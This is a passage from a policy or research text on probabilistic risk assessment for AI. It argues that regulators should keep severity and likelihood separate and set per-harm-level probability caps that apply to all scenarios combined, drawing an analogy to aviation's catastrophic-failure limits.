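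The simplest alternative is to keep severity and likelihood separate. PRA for AI already records both, and of the 1,128 possible pairs of different cells from LL-1 to LL-8, 708 (63%) can be ranked without a combined score because one cell is at least as high as the other on both scales. For the rest, somebody has to decide how much likelihood offsets how much severity. Regulators can make that decision openly by setting a maximum probability for each level of harm. Aviation does this for its worst failures, and Wisakanto and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI regulator could require every scenario at HSL-5 to stay below a stated probability, and a developer couldn't then offset a breach with good scores elsewhere. The limit would also have to apply to all such scenarios combined, since otherwise a developer could pass by splitting one large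 risk into smaller entries.
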